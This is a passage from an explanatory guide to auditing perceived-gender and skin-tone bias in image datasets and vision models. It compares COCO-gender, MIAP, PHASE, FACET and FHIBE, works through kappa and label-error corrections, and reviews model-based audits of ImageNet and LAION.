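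Drawing boxes with a detector is quicker than asking annotators to draw every one, but it can introduce the bias that an auditor wants to measure. If the detector misses women more often than men in some settings, the women it misses never enter the dataset. The manual check can't recover them because it covers only the boxes the detector found.

Three workers on Mechanical Turk labelled each person in three rounds: first age and gender, then skin colour and ethnicity, then emotion and activity. In the first two rounds they saw only the cropped figure, so that the surroundings would not influence them. This is an advantage over COCO-gender, whose workers saw the whole picture. A worker who sees a blurred figure at a stove might choose "female" because of the stove, and the label would then contain the stereotype that an auditor hopes to detect. Cropping reduces this risk but doesn't remove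 it, because clothes and hand-held objects are still visible.

The gender options were man, woman and unsure. The table lists the options for each attribute, except "unsure", and shows how much the workers agreed on the training images.

| Attribute | Options | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Man, woman | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Age | Baby, child, young adult, adult, senior | 48.8% | 0.44 |
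| Skin colour | Six Fitzpatrick types | 27.1% | 0.24 |
| Skin colour, merged | Lighter, darker | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| Ethnicity | Seven groups and "other" | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Emotion | Happiness, sadness, fear, anger, neutral | 46.5% | 0.37 |
| Activity | Ten groups, such as sports, work and posing | 61.8% | 0.65 |

Fleiss' kappa does the same job as Cohen's kappa but works for more than two labellers. The figure for gender can be roughly reconstructed from the published shares. Workers labelled 63.6 per cent of people as men and 35.1 per cent as women, so two workers who answered at random in these proportions would agree about 53 per cent of the time:

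0.636² + 0.351² ≈ 0.53

In practice, all three workers agreed on 92.5 per cent of people, and exactly two agreed on a further 7.1 per cent. When only two of three agree, one of the three possible pairs matches. The average agreement between two workers is therefore about 95 per cent:

0.925 + 0.071 × ⅓ ≈ 0.95

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

(0.95 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.89

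This kappa is high, while the kappa for the six skin types is so low that Garcia and colleagues mostly use the merged skin types. Agreement also depends on who the workers are. Of the 84 workers, 73.8 per cent were from the United States and 20.2 per cent from India, and workers with similar backgrounds may share the same assumptions. The release includes each worker's answers and an anonymised survey of their age, gender, nationality and skin type, so other researchers can check whether these traits affected the labels.

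Among people labelled as a man or a woman, women make up 35.6 per cent in PHASE and 33.3 per cent in COCO-gender, so by this measure PHASE, the web-gathered dataset, is slightly more balanced. Garcia and colleagues conclude instead that Conceptual Captions has a larger gender gap than COCO, because men lead women by 28.5 percentage points in PHASE and by 23.7 in COCO-gender. That difference does not support their conclusion, because more than a quarter of the people in COCO-gender are labelled "unsure", against at most 1.3 per cent in PHASE, and a large unsure group shrinks the percentage-point gap between men and women. Shares from datasets with different rules for "unsure" are comparable only after the auditor removes that group.

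Garcia and colleagues labelled a whole image only if every labelled person in it had the same gender. They would discard a picture of a woman with a smaller man beside her, which COCO-gender counts as female. This makes the groups cleaner but leaves out most scenes with both women and men.

### FACET

FACET, which has 31,702 images and 49,551 labelled people, links perceived gender to 52 specific roles, such as nurse, guitarist and skateboarder. COCO-gender and MIAP do not record people's occupations, and PHASE has only a broad category for work.

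Gustafson and colleagues chose the roles from WordNet's "person" branch, the source of ImageNet's people subtree. They removed offensive categories, which left 1,239 candidates, the same number that Yang and colleagues had marked as safe. They then required each role to have at least 500 pictures in ImageNet and to be no more than five levels below "person", which excludes narrow specialities such as surgeon. Finally, they focused on jobs, sports, art and leisure. Because every role is an ImageNet category, an auditor can test a model trained on the full ImageNet without retraining it.

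The photographs come from SA-1B, a large collection that Meta released for training models to outline objects. To find candidates, the team searched the captions and tags of about six million images for words related to each role, such as "flute" for a flutist. They did not use a model for this, because a model that recognises male guitarists more easily than female ones would have selected too many men. Captions can be biased too, if people mention a woman's job less often than a man's.

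The labelling had four main stages:

1. Annotators checked whether anyone in the picture fitted a candidate role. This removed about 80 per cent of the images, including those with more than five matching people.
2. They drew a box around each matching person and gave a main role, with a second one if needed. Someone in scrubs could be both "doctor" and "nurse".
3. Three annotators rated each person's skin on the Monk scale, which has ten tones and more variety at the darker end than Fitzpatrick's.
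4. An annotator recorded perceived gender presentation, age group, hair, lighting and other features.

FACET instructed annotators to label gender by how stereotypically male or female a person's attributes looked, so they applied stereotypes openly. They could also choose "cannot be determined" or a label for attributes outside the binary, which they gave to only 95 people.

The annotators had more training than ordinary crowdworkers. Gustafson and colleagues gave them sample tasks with known answers and admitted only those who scored high enough. Beginners often drew one box around both a guitarist and the guitar, and the team corrected this before letting them work on the final images. For each role, the instructions showed at least one person who looked more stereotypically male and one who looked more stereotypically female. The 165 people who passed came from the United States (51),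 the Philippines (40), Colombia (21), Kenya (20), Spain (15), Egypt (14) and Taiwan (4).

For skin tone, FACET publishes the combined answers of three annotators, but for gender it has only one annotator's answer per person. Users therefore can't calculate how often annotators agree on gender, or catch mistakes by comparing their answers. This matters more because users have since suspected errors in FACET's labels.

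Boxes cover only people who fit one of the 52 roles. A woman watching a guitarist gets no box, so a picture with one labelled person may also show others. Gustafson and colleagues test classification on the pictures with one labelled person, of which there are about 21,000. An auditor who needs pictures showing only one woman or one man should first check these for bystanders.

### Access and choice of dataset

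The labels come with different conditions, which sometimes decide the choice before any question of quality arises.

| Dataset | Size | Who labelled gender | Gender options | Label belongs to | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender, 2017 | About 25,000 images | Nobody directly; taken from captions | Male, female | Image | Public repository |
| COCO-gender, 2021 | 15,762 images, 28,315 people | Three crowdworkers | Male, female, unsure | Person, with a rule for images | Free for research |
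| MIAP | 100,000 images, 454,331 boxes | Paid workers in India | Predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine, unknown | Person or group | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 |
| PHASE | 18,889 images, 35,347 people | Three crowdworkers | Man, woman, unsure | Person | Public repository; for research on bias |
| FACET | 31,702 images, 49,551 people | One trained annotator | More stereotypically male, more stereotypically female, outside the binary, cannot be determined | Person | Non-commercial evaluation only |

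MIAP and FACET still had official pages in mid-2026. In June, Google's *Open Images Extended* page offered the MIAP boxes and a script for downloading the pictures. The licence allows anyone to share and adapt the labels, including commercially, if they credit the source. Google says it does not condone using them to build gender or age classifiers, but this seems to be a request, since the licence does not forbid it.

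FACET's conditions are stricter. Meta's *FACET Dataset* (2023) page, online in July 2026, permits use only for measuring the robustness or fairness of vision models in non-commercial research. Before downloading, users must accept terms that forbid training on the labels. A company should get legal advice before using FACET to check a product it plans to sell.

The COCO-gender and PHASE papers link to public repositories, but an auditor should confirm that the files are still there before relying on them. The pictures for PHASE may be harder to get than the labels, because they come from Conceptual Captions, which is a list of web addresses. Garcia and colleagues could download only about 2.1 million of its roughly 3.3 million pictures, presumably because many links had stopped working, and more will have stopped working since.

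The best dataset depends on the question:

- To test how a model describes women and men, use the 2021 COCO-gender labels. Each picture has five human captions to compare with the model's, but the auditor must know which division of COCO the model was trained on.
- To test whether a detector misses women more often than men, use MIAP. Its annotators tried to mark everyone in the picture.
- To test how a model matches web pictures with their text, or to compare perceived gender with ethnicity, emotion or activity, use PHASE. Its validation images are the safer choice, because several models have trained on Conceptual Captions.
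- To test whether a model recognises women and men equally well in particular roles, use FACET, after checking that the role has enough people of each gender.
- To test skin colour and gender together, use FACET, PHASE or the 2021 COCO-gender labels, though darker-skinned women are scarce in all three.

Auditors have to account for spurious features in all four datasets. They cannot use any of them for comparisons involving non-binary people, because such comparisons require photographs of people who have stated their own gender.

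## Labelling people in web photographs with models

MIAP, the largest of the hand-labelled datasets, has about 454,000 boxes. The images in LAION-400M show about 200 million people large enough to label. Labelling gender alone by hand, with three workers per person as in PHASE, would take 600 million judgements. Auditors of such collections therefore use one model to find the people and another to label them.

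This makes the audit circular, because the auditor counts the women in a dataset with a tool that may work less well on women. If the tool labels many women as men, the auditor will count too few women and will not be able to detect the mistake from the total.

### How a biased labeller miscounts ImageNet

Dulhanty and Wong's 2019 study, *Auditing ImageNet*, is a good case because they tested their own tools and published the results. They ran a face detector over the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet's 1,000-category subset and the 1.18 million images in its people subtree. A second model scored each face from 0 to 1 for gender, with 0.5 dividing "male" from "female".

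The face detector did about equally well on women and men, but the gender model was more accurate for men. On APPA-REAL, a collection of faces with crowdsourced ages, it correctly classified 94.2 per cent of men and 88.0 per cent of women. Dulhanty and Wong then tried it on the parliamentary portraits from *Gender Shades*, which have labels for skin type.

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
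|---|---|---|
| I (lightest) | 100% | 98.31% |
| II | 100% | 97.14% |
| III | 100% | 95.08% |
| IV | 100% | 86.11% |
| V | 100% | 68.79% |
| VI (darkest) | 100% | 62.77% |

Suppose a dataset contains 500 women and 500 men with type VI skin. The model would label all the men correctly but would label 186 of the women as men. An auditor using these labels would count 314 women among the 1,000 people, or 31 per cent, when the true share is 50 per cent.

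The same calculation works for any labeller with two answers. If *p* is the true share of women, *w* the accuracy on women and *m* the accuracy on men, then:

measured share of women = *p* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*)

A labeller that is equally accurate for women and men can still give the wrong share of each. If women are 35 per cent of a dataset and the labeller is 90 per cent accurate for both groups, the measured share of women is 38 per cent, because more men are mislabelled as women than women as men.

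Dulhanty and Wong found that 41.62 per cent of the faces in the 1,000-category subset, and 31.11 per cent of those in the people subtree, came out as female. They warned that these labels were biased and offered them as a baseline for better models to improve on. An auditor who knows *w* and *m* can also turn the formula round to estimate the true share:

*p* = (measured share − (1 − *m*)) ÷ (*w* + *m* − 1)

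Corrected with the accuracies from APPA-REAL, the share of women in the 1,000-category subset is about 44 per cent. Corrected with the overall accuracies from the parliamentary portraits (83.57 per cent for women, 100 per cent for men), it is 50 per cent. The lower figure is probably more accurate, because Buolamwini and Gebru deliberately included many darker-skinned women in the portraits, and such women seem to be rare in ImageNet. For the people subtree, the two corrections give 31 and 37 per cent, so men outnumber women there either way.

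A biased labeller can still be useful for comparisons if its error rates stay roughly constant. In *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV News*, Hong, Crichton and colleagues (2020) used models to find 263 million faces and label their gender. For every hour that men's faces were on screen, women's faces were on screen for 0.41 hours at the start of the decade and 0.54 hours at the end. Constant error rates would distort both figures but would not by themselves produce a rise. A change in the mix of people on screen could produce one if the labeller is less accurate for some groups than for others.

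The ImageNet audit also ranked categories by gender. In the 1,000-category subset, several kinds of fish were among the most male categories, including barracouta (94 per cent) and tench (92 per cent), presumably because anglers pose with their catch. Golden retrievers and cocker spaniels were among the most female. The people pictured in a category can therefore be mostly one gender even when the category has nothing to do with people.

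Some categories in the people subtree may have come out as 100 per cent male or female by chance. A category qualified for the ranking if it had at least 20 images and the detector found faces in at least 15 per cent of them, which could mean only three images with faces. If women and men are equally common, three faces will all be of the same gender a quarter of the time.

### How LAION-400M got its labels

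Before anyone had labelled the people in LAION-400M, researchers could use the captions to infer gender. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used captions that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. Of the 18,742 such captions with "nurse", 69.0 per cent had a female pronoun. Of the 11,939 with "CEO", 74.2 per cent had a male pronoun. This method takes little effort, but it leaves out every caption without a pronoun, and the pronoun may refer to someone who is not in the picture.

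Girrbach and colleagues labelled the pictures in LAION-400M themselves. The dataset is a list of web addresses, and in September 2022 they could still download 90.7 per cent of the images.

**Finding people.** They used the object detector YOLO11 to draw a box around each whole person. They set a low threshold for accepting a box because later steps can remove false detections but can't recover missed people. One annotator then checked 200 images. The boxes were right in 82.5 per cent of the images, 10 per cent had a box around something that was not human, and 7.5 per cent had at least one person without a box.

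A detector that misses more women than men would skew every later count, so the team also ran it on PHASE and FACET. It found 98 per cent of the labelled people in PHASE and 95 per cent in FACET. The rates for women and men differed slightly in each, but the direction of the difference was reversed between the two datasets. PHASE is a weak test because its boxes came from a detector. The FACET result is better evidence because people drew those boxes by hand.

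**Removing small figures.** To find the smallest size at which a figure's gender is still readable, the team shrank 1,286 people from PHASE to a range of sizes and compared two models' answers with the human labels. At 30 pixels on the shorter side, the better model reached 90 per cent accuracy and a kappa above 0.8. The team discarded every box below that size, which cut the total from 277 million to 200 million. The labels therefore describe people who are fairly prominent in a picture. If men are more often distant figures, for example on a football pitch, this step lowers their share.

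Three question-answering models (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) each labelled the same sample of 3 million image crops of people. The options were "female", "male", "mixed" for a crop showing people of both genders, and "unclear". The prompt told the models to name a gender only if they were sure, and the team shuffled the options because models can favour a particular answer letter. All three models gave the same answer for about 2.2 million crops (73 per cent), and the team drew its training examples from these. Only 18,997 crops were unanimously labelled "mixed", so about a quarter of the training examples in that category were ones that just two models had labelled "mixed".

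Models may agree on a wrong label because they share a stereotype. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models, including other versions of InternVL and LLaVA, on generated pictures of faceless figures at work. When told to guess male or female, all four called every firefighter male. They also called 88 to 97 per cent of hairdressers male, although 92 per cent of hairdressers in the United States are women.

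When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked only what the person was doing, three of the four models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, mentioned it more often and called 80 per cent of the delivery drivers male. The "unclear" option in the LAION-400M prompt should therefore have prevented many guesses about gender, but probably not all.

Such guesses are especially harmful in an audit of occupations. If a dataset contains pictures of 1,000 firefighters, 100 of them women, and masks hide the faces of half the women and half the men, a labeller that calls every masked figure male would find 50 women instead of 100. The auditor would then report a stronger link between firefighting and men than the dataset contains.

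**Training a classifier.** Running three large models on 200 million boxes would be expensive, so the team trained a smaller model, a version of SigLIP, to label the whole dataset. They took 100,000 of the examples the large models agreed on, 25,000 per category, and used 80,000 of them for training.

| Test images | Where the reference labels came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the team's own set | Agreement between models | 97.2% |
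| PHASE | Three crowdworkers | 95% |
| FACET | One trained annotator | 90% |

The 97.2 per cent figure measures the classifier's agreement with other models, almost entirely on easy pictures, where those models had agreed with each other. It does not measure accuracy on LAION-400M. The test excluded the 27 per cent of the sample on which the models disagreed, but the classifier had to label such pictures in the full dataset. If it were right on 97.2 per cent of the easy pictures and, say, 70 per cent of the others, its overall accuracy would be about 90 per cent.

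PHASE and FACET are better tests because people labelled them, although Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower score on FACET to errors in its labels. Neither dataset gives the error rate on LAION-400M, which consists of different photographs.

To check the classifier, two annotators labelled 648 LAION-400M images, chosen to cover its gender and ethnicity labels. The classifier never labelled an image "male" that the annotators labelled "female", or the reverse. The disagreements involved the labels "unclear" and "mixed". Sometimes the classifier assigned a gender to a mostly hidden person, apparently from the clothes, when the annotators thought nobody could tell the person's gender.

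This is strong evidence that the classifier does not fail as badly as the one used on ImageNet in 2019. If the 648 images were spread evenly over two genders and seven ethnic groups, there would be about 46 for each combination. A model that misclassified 37 per cent of darker-skinned women would have made around 17 mistakes in 46 images of them. Smaller biases could still have gone undetected, since finding no errors in 46 images is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 per cent.

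For ethnicity, the classifier's agreement with the annotators was much lower (a kappa of 0.638), but the two annotators agreed with each other only slightly more (0.654). The main problem is that people disagree about who belongs in which category. The way the team found training examples may be another. The team searched for captions with country names and related words, then kept only the figures that all three models assigned to the matching group. The models agreed on 33.5 per cent of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7 per cent for "Latino", so the training examples for "Latino" were a small and probably stereotypical selection.

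### Who is in LAION-400M

About 42 per cent of the boxes show men and 35 per cent show women. If an auditor leaves out the remaining 23 per cent, which are mixed or unclear, women make up about 45 per cent of the rest. Applying that figure to all the boxes assumes that the people without a clear label divide in the same way as the others. In the extreme case where they were all women, women would be the majority.

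Missing labels can badly distort the measured shares of groups when they are more common in one group. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) gives an example from a related field, guessing ethnicity from names. Haiku, a language model, gave no label to 75.0 per cent of Black voters, 67.5 per cent of White voters, 29.4 per cent of Asian voters and 18.2 per cent of Hispanic voters. In a sample with equal numbers of the four groups, Black voters would make up only about 12 per cent of those labelled, instead of 25 per cent, even if every label were right. In LAION-400M, more than half the boxes have no clear ethnicity, so the shares of ethnic groups are much less certain than those of women and men.

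To study which words go with which people, Girrbach and colleagues collected all the captions containing any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief" and "fraud". They left out pictures with mixed or unclear labels and compared the people in the rest with the people in the dataset as a whole:

relative change = share among pictures with crime words ÷ share in the whole dataset − 1

Men were over-represented by 57 per cent in the pictures with crime words. If they were half of the whole dataset, for example, they would be 78.5 per cent of these pictures. People labelled Black were over-represented by 51 per cent and people labelled Middle Eastern by 206 per cent, while those labelled White were under-represented by 22 per cent.

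Crime words in these pairs appear mostly beside pictures of men, and a model trained on the pairs will be exposed to that pattern whatever its cause. A caption with the word "murderer" may not accuse the person shown, who could be a detective, a victim's father or an actor. Some words on the list are also ambiguous, including "battery", which in web captions probably often refers to the kind that powers a phone.

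Whether captions for men or women look worse depends on the measure. Among captions that were not neutral, a third of those for men were negative, compared with a fifth of those for women. But a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to captions for women. Its training data concentrated on hatred of women and immigrants, and many of the captions it flagged were sexual, so this difference too depends partly on the model doing the labelling.

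### Does the bias pass into the models?

Girrbach and colleagues used the labels, which they share only on request, to compare a dataset's bias with a model's, word by word. They started with several thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. To measure the dataset's bias for each word, they took the pictures that had the word in their caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

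For CLIP, the model's bias was an association score. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely CLIP's lists of numbers for a word and a picture match. For a word *c*, the score is:

*d*(*c*) = (mean similarity to pictures of women − mean similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation of the similarity over all the pictures

Suppose "nurse" has a mean similarity of 0.24 to the pictures of women and 0.22 to those of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02. The score is then (0.24 − 0.22) ÷ 0.02 = 1, so "nurse" is one standard deviation closer to women. A negative score would mean it is closer to men.

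The team had Stable Diffusion generate 100 pictures of one person for each word and measured bias as the share of pictures showing women. They tested versions 1.1 and 1.4, which were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger dataset that the team expected to be similar to LAION-400M.

| Model | Pictures used to measure its bias | Correlation with dataset bias | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
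| CLIP | LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | PHASE | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| CLIP | CausalFaces (artificial faces) | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Its own output | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Its own output | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The finding that the data predict "60 to 70 per cent" of gender bias comes from the R² values in the last column. R² is the share of the variation between words that a straight line accounts for. A word associated with women in the captions is usually associated with women in the model too, and the line predicts the strength of the model's association fairly well.

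The R² does not show that the data cause 60 to 70 per cent of the bias, or that balancing them would remove that much. It also does not show whether a model exaggerates the imbalance in its data. Suppose three words have 40, 50 and 60 per cent women in the data, and a generator produces 10, 50 and 90 per cent women for them. A straight line fits perfectly and R² is 1, but the generator has made the imbalance four times as large. The actual models also leaned more male than the data. CLIP tended to associate words with men when the data paired them equally with women and men, and Stable Diffusion produced mostly men for many words that appeared mainly with women.

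There are other reasons to be cautious about inferring cause from the correlation. Words that appear with women also appear with particular clothes, places and other words, any of which might have caused the model's bias. Related models did much of the labelling on both sides of the comparison, so shared mistakes could raise the correlation. For the smaller groups of 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, the correlation was positive but low, and a straight line fitted the data poorly.

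An experiment that changes the training data gives better evidence. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP-type models, each on a billion image-text pairs. They trained some on the original data and others on a version with balanced numbers of perceived women and men and no correlation between gender and occupation. Balancing reduced but did not remove the models' tendency to link occupations with one gender, so the data were part of the cause.

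One explanation is that a model can learn the bias indirectly. It may link pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried to prevent this by also removing correlations between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases, but the links between gender and occupation were then worse than with simple balancing. They suspect that the data could not satisfy so many conditions at once. They also had to infer gender and occupation from the pictures and texts, so mistakes in those labels may have left some of the original imbalance.

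### A face-based audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B has billions of image-text pairs, and the most detailed count of the people in it relies on a sample. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled 1,004,277 of the dataset's web addresses, about half from the English part and half from the multilingual part. They obtained 464,161 images, ran a face detector on them and discarded faces smaller than 48 by 48 pixels, which left 79,902 faces.

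They then labelled every face with two widely used tools, FairFace and DeepFace. FairFace classified 57 to 61 per cent of the faces as male, with the higher share in the multilingual part, while DeepFace classified over 70 per cent as male in both parts. Since both tools labelled the same faces, the difference comes entirely from the tools.

This gap is larger than the tools' published accuracies would suggest. FairFace is 94 per cent accurate on its own benchmark, and DeepFace is 97.4 per cent accurate on a different one. If both tools were that accurate here, they could disagree on at most 8.6 per cent of the faces (6 per cent where FairFace is wrong plus 2.6 per cent where DeepFace is), and the shares of faces they label male could differ by at most 8.6 points. In the English part, those shares differ by at least 13 points, so at least one tool must be less accurate on these web photographs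 than on its benchmark.

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, found FairFace 97.0 per cent accurate for gender on the Chicago Face Database, a standard collection of portraits. This makes FairFace's lower estimate more believable, though web photographs are harder to label than portraits.

The audit gives a margin of error of 0.51 percentage points for the English part, which accounts only for sampling error. It excludes labelling errors, which are evidently far larger, and any difference between the images still online and the 54 per cent the team could not obtain. A bigger sample would shrink the margin but would not reduce the disagreement between FairFace and DeepFace.

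Both tools show a majority of men and several of the same patterns within the data. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured these patterns with Ducher's Z, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two attributes are unrelated. When the link is positive, Z is the amount by which the actual overlap exceeds the expected overlap, divided by the largest possible excess. Suppose 40 per cent of faces are women and 30 per cent are people in their twenties. If the two attributes were unrelated, 12 per cent of faces would be women in their twenties, and the highest possible figure is 30 per cent. If the actual figure is 18 per cent, Z is (18 − 12) ÷ (30 − 12), or 0.33.

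With FairFace's labels, Z for women in their twenties was 0.35. Both sets of labels showed more young women and older men than expected, but the shift from women to men came at about age 30 with FairFace and 40 with DeepFace. Black women were under-represented according to DeepFace but slightly over-represented according to FairFace. The ImageNet audit showed that gender models may miscount darker-skinned women most, so neither result can be relied on unless people check it.

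The audit also found that men's faces were more often labelled angry (Z = 0.42) and women's happy (0.19). The labels came from a third model, which is right only 66.4 per cent of the time on its own test set. If that model is more likely to label a man's face angry than a woman's with the same expression, it will produce some of this pattern by itself.

| | ImageNet, 2019 | LAION-400M | LAION-5B sample |
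|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a label | Face | Whole person | Face |
| Smallest size accepted | No fixed size; detector at least 90% confident | 30 pixels on the shorter side | 48 by 48 pixels |
| Gender answers | Male, female | Male, female, mixed, unclear | Male, female |
| Women's share of those labelled male or female | 42% (1,000 categories), 31% (people subtree) | About 45% | 39–43% (FairFace), under 30% (DeepFace) |

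Face crops show little of a person's clothes and surroundings, so a model that labels faces is less likely to label someone a man because of a hard hat. However, this method misses people who are turned away, masked or far from the camera, and they may be more common in some occupations than in others. Labelling whole-person boxes includes many of these people, but their clothes can then influence the label. The different shares in the table do not show which method is more accurate, because the datasets also differ.

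An auditor can settle much of this by having people label a random sample from the same dataset and calculating the model's accuracy for each group. With 400 hand-labelled women, an accuracy of 90 per cent would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gap like the one between FairFace and DeepFace, and to correct the count with the formula above.

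## Collecting photographs with consent, and the law on holding the labels

Anyone who labels web photographs, by hand or with a model, has to guess the gender of strangers who never agreed to take part. The alternative is to pay people for photographs and ask them to report their own gender. This puts auditors in a safer legal position but costs far more, and the photographs tend to be tidier than those a model processes in use.

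### Casual Conversations

Meta's Casual Conversations datasets were the main forerunner. The first version, from 2021, has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities. Participants stated their own age and gender, and trained annotators labelled their apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale. The second version, from 2023, has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Its participants also reported their language, location and any disability, and annotators used both the Fitzpatrick and the Monk scale.

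Xiang and colleagues, who built Sony's FHIBE partly to improve on these datasets, list several limits. People in the second version face the camera, mostly indoors, and only their head and shoulders are visible. This framing suits tests of face analysis, but an auditor can't use it to test whether a model recognises a female firefighter or detects a woman on a bicycle. Neither version has participants from Africa or Europe, and neither has the outlines and body landmarks needed to test models that locate people. Xiang and colleagues also found no details of how Meta obtained consent for the second version.

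### How Sony built FHIBE

Sony AI, a research division of Sony, hired outside companies to recruit the people in FHIBE. According to the dataset's *Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony considered ten vendors, gave six of them a small trial and chose four, after checking their security, the diversity of their workers and whether earlier workers had complained or sued. The 28,703 images that Sony collected came from three vendors.

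Participants could each submit up to ten photographs, including old ones, taken with a digital camera or phone released in 2011 or later. Each photograph had to show one or two people, each of whom had consented. At least 70 per cent of a vendor's images had to show the main person's whole body. Filters, digital zoom and blurred backgrounds were not allowed.

Most labels came from the participants, because they knew the answers best.

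| Who supplied the label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Each person shown | Pronouns, age, ancestry, nationality, skin tone, hair, facial marks, pose, activity |
| The person who submitted the image | Scene, weather, lighting, camera position |
| Annotators | Face boxes, outlines of body parts and clothing, 33 landmarks on face and body, head pose, camera distance |
| The camera's own file | Make and model, shutter speed, other settings |

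Vendors' checkers could add their own judgment of visible traits such as hairstyle, but it did not replace the participant's answer. They were told not to check pronouns.

FHIBE has six pronoun categories, and participants could also choose "prefer not to say". In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), the project's leader explains that people more often make their pronouns public, and that pronouns reveal less about someone's identity, history or biology than gender identity or sex. One passage of the datasheet lists gender identity and biological sex among the self-reported attributes, but its full table of labels includes pronouns and neither of those, so the passage is probably a mistake.

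**Consent.** Everyone shown signed a form designed to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Vendors had to warn people that strangers might misuse their published photographs, for example in deepfakes or fake dating profiles. They could not pay participants to recruit others or help them through the forms, since either might have pressured people to sign. Bystanders had signed nothing, so Sony used an image generator to paint over them, along with details such as number plates. This changed about 10 per cent of the images. Xiang and colleagues tested models on four tasks, using the images before and after the change, and found no significant difference in performance.

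Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to the people photographed was 12 times that minimum.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony aims to act within 30 days, replaces the image with a similar one where it can, and tells every registered user to delete the old version. It cannot undo publications or software that others have already based on the data, and the consent process made this clear to participants.

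### Fraud, and what remained after the checks

Paying people per photograph gives them a reason to submit photographs of other people. Vendors offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which made false claims more profitable. Sony's team searched for the images online and looked for contradictions, such as a landmark that did not match the stated location.

| | Images |
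|---|---|
| Collected from vendors | 28,703 |
| Removed for poor quality or for breaking the specifications | 6,868 |
| Removed for problems with consent or copyright forms | 5,855 |
| Removed as suspicious | 3,848 |
| Removed for other reasons | 1,814 |
| Released | 10,318 |

The 1,814 images include a few with errors or offensive content. Most of the rest were probably surplus, because Sony randomly removed images from groups that had more than it needed.

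To estimate how much fraud was left, a specialist searched by hand for images of 400 randomly chosen participants and found 14 of them online, or 3.5 per cent. Sony removed those 14. If the rate was the same among the roughly 1,600 people not sampled, a similar search would find photographs of about 55 people still in FHIBE. Some of them may have posted the pictures themselves and submitted them honestly, but a search would also miss any stolen photograph that was never online.

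The anti-fraud checks reduced the number of fraudulent images but also made the dataset less balanced, because the images they removed more often showed older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry.

### What FHIBE found by pronoun group

Xiang and colleagues tested models on eight narrow tasks, such as finding faces, and then tested CLIP and BLIP-2, an older question-answering model. The gender gaps they describe are between people who use "she/her" and people who use "he/him". The gaps do not all favor the same group.

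| Task | Models | Result | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faces | RetinaFace, MTCNN | Better for she/her | Baldness among he/him (RetinaFace) |
| Matching two photographs of one person | ArcFace, CurricularFace, FaceNet | Worse for she/her | More varied hairstyles among she/her |
| Choosing a gender description | CLIP | Gender-neutral label for 69% of he/him, 38% of she/her | Men treated as the default |
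| Answering questions about a person | BLIP-2 | Wrong pronoun five times as often for she/her | None tested |

To look for explanations of the scores on the narrow tasks, the team trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict each image's score from its labels. They treated the labels that improved the prediction most as candidate causes, then used a single decision tree to check whether each label went with better or worse scores. They also searched for combinations of labels that often occurred with low scores.

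For RetinaFace, one strong candidate explanation was the absence of visible hair. Among people with no visible hair, those using "he/him" were often bald, while those using "she/her" usually wore a close-fitting head covering that left the outline of the face clear. The team concluded that bald heads make faces harder to detect.

Some of the gap may come from how the test scores a detector rather than from missed faces. The test compares the detector's box with one drawn by an annotator, and applies ten thresholds for the overlap, from 50 to 95 per cent. A box with an overlap of 82 per cent passes seven of the ten, so the detector loses points although it found the face. Without a hairline it is less obvious where a face ends, so the detector and the annotator may put the top of the box in different places.

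In the matching test, a model has to match two photographs of the same person while wrongly matching only one in a thousand pairs of different people. Someone who wears her hair up in one photograph and down in the next is harder to match. If this causes the model's errors on women, a developer could make the model less sensitive to hairstyles, which would cost less than collecting more photographs of women and would expose fewer of them. But both hair explanations rest on correlations, because nobody changed a person's hair and ran the model again.

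CLIP made the fewest gender mistakes when people's hairstyles matched the stereotype for their pronouns, and it often misgendered men with long hair. A neutral label is not an error, so the gap of 31 percentage points in neutral labels shows only that CLIP used gendered labels more often for women than for men.

The team asked BLIP-2 why a person was likeable, what their job was and what crime they had committed. The questions did not mention gender, but answers to the likeability question included "because she is a woman". The crime question has no correct answer, and BLIP-2 gave toxic replies more often for people using "he/him", people with darker skin and people of African or Asian ancestry. The team had chosen the wordings that drew the most replies, so an ordinary user would probably see such answers less often than the team did.

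CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023. These results show what an auditor can do with FHIBE, but they are poor evidence about the question-answering models in use in late 2026.

### Cost and use since release

The images cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 per image collected. Checking, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000. The total comes to roughly $74 per released image, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project for two to three years. Xiang and colleagues mention GeoDE, a dataset of objects without people, which cost $1.08 per image.

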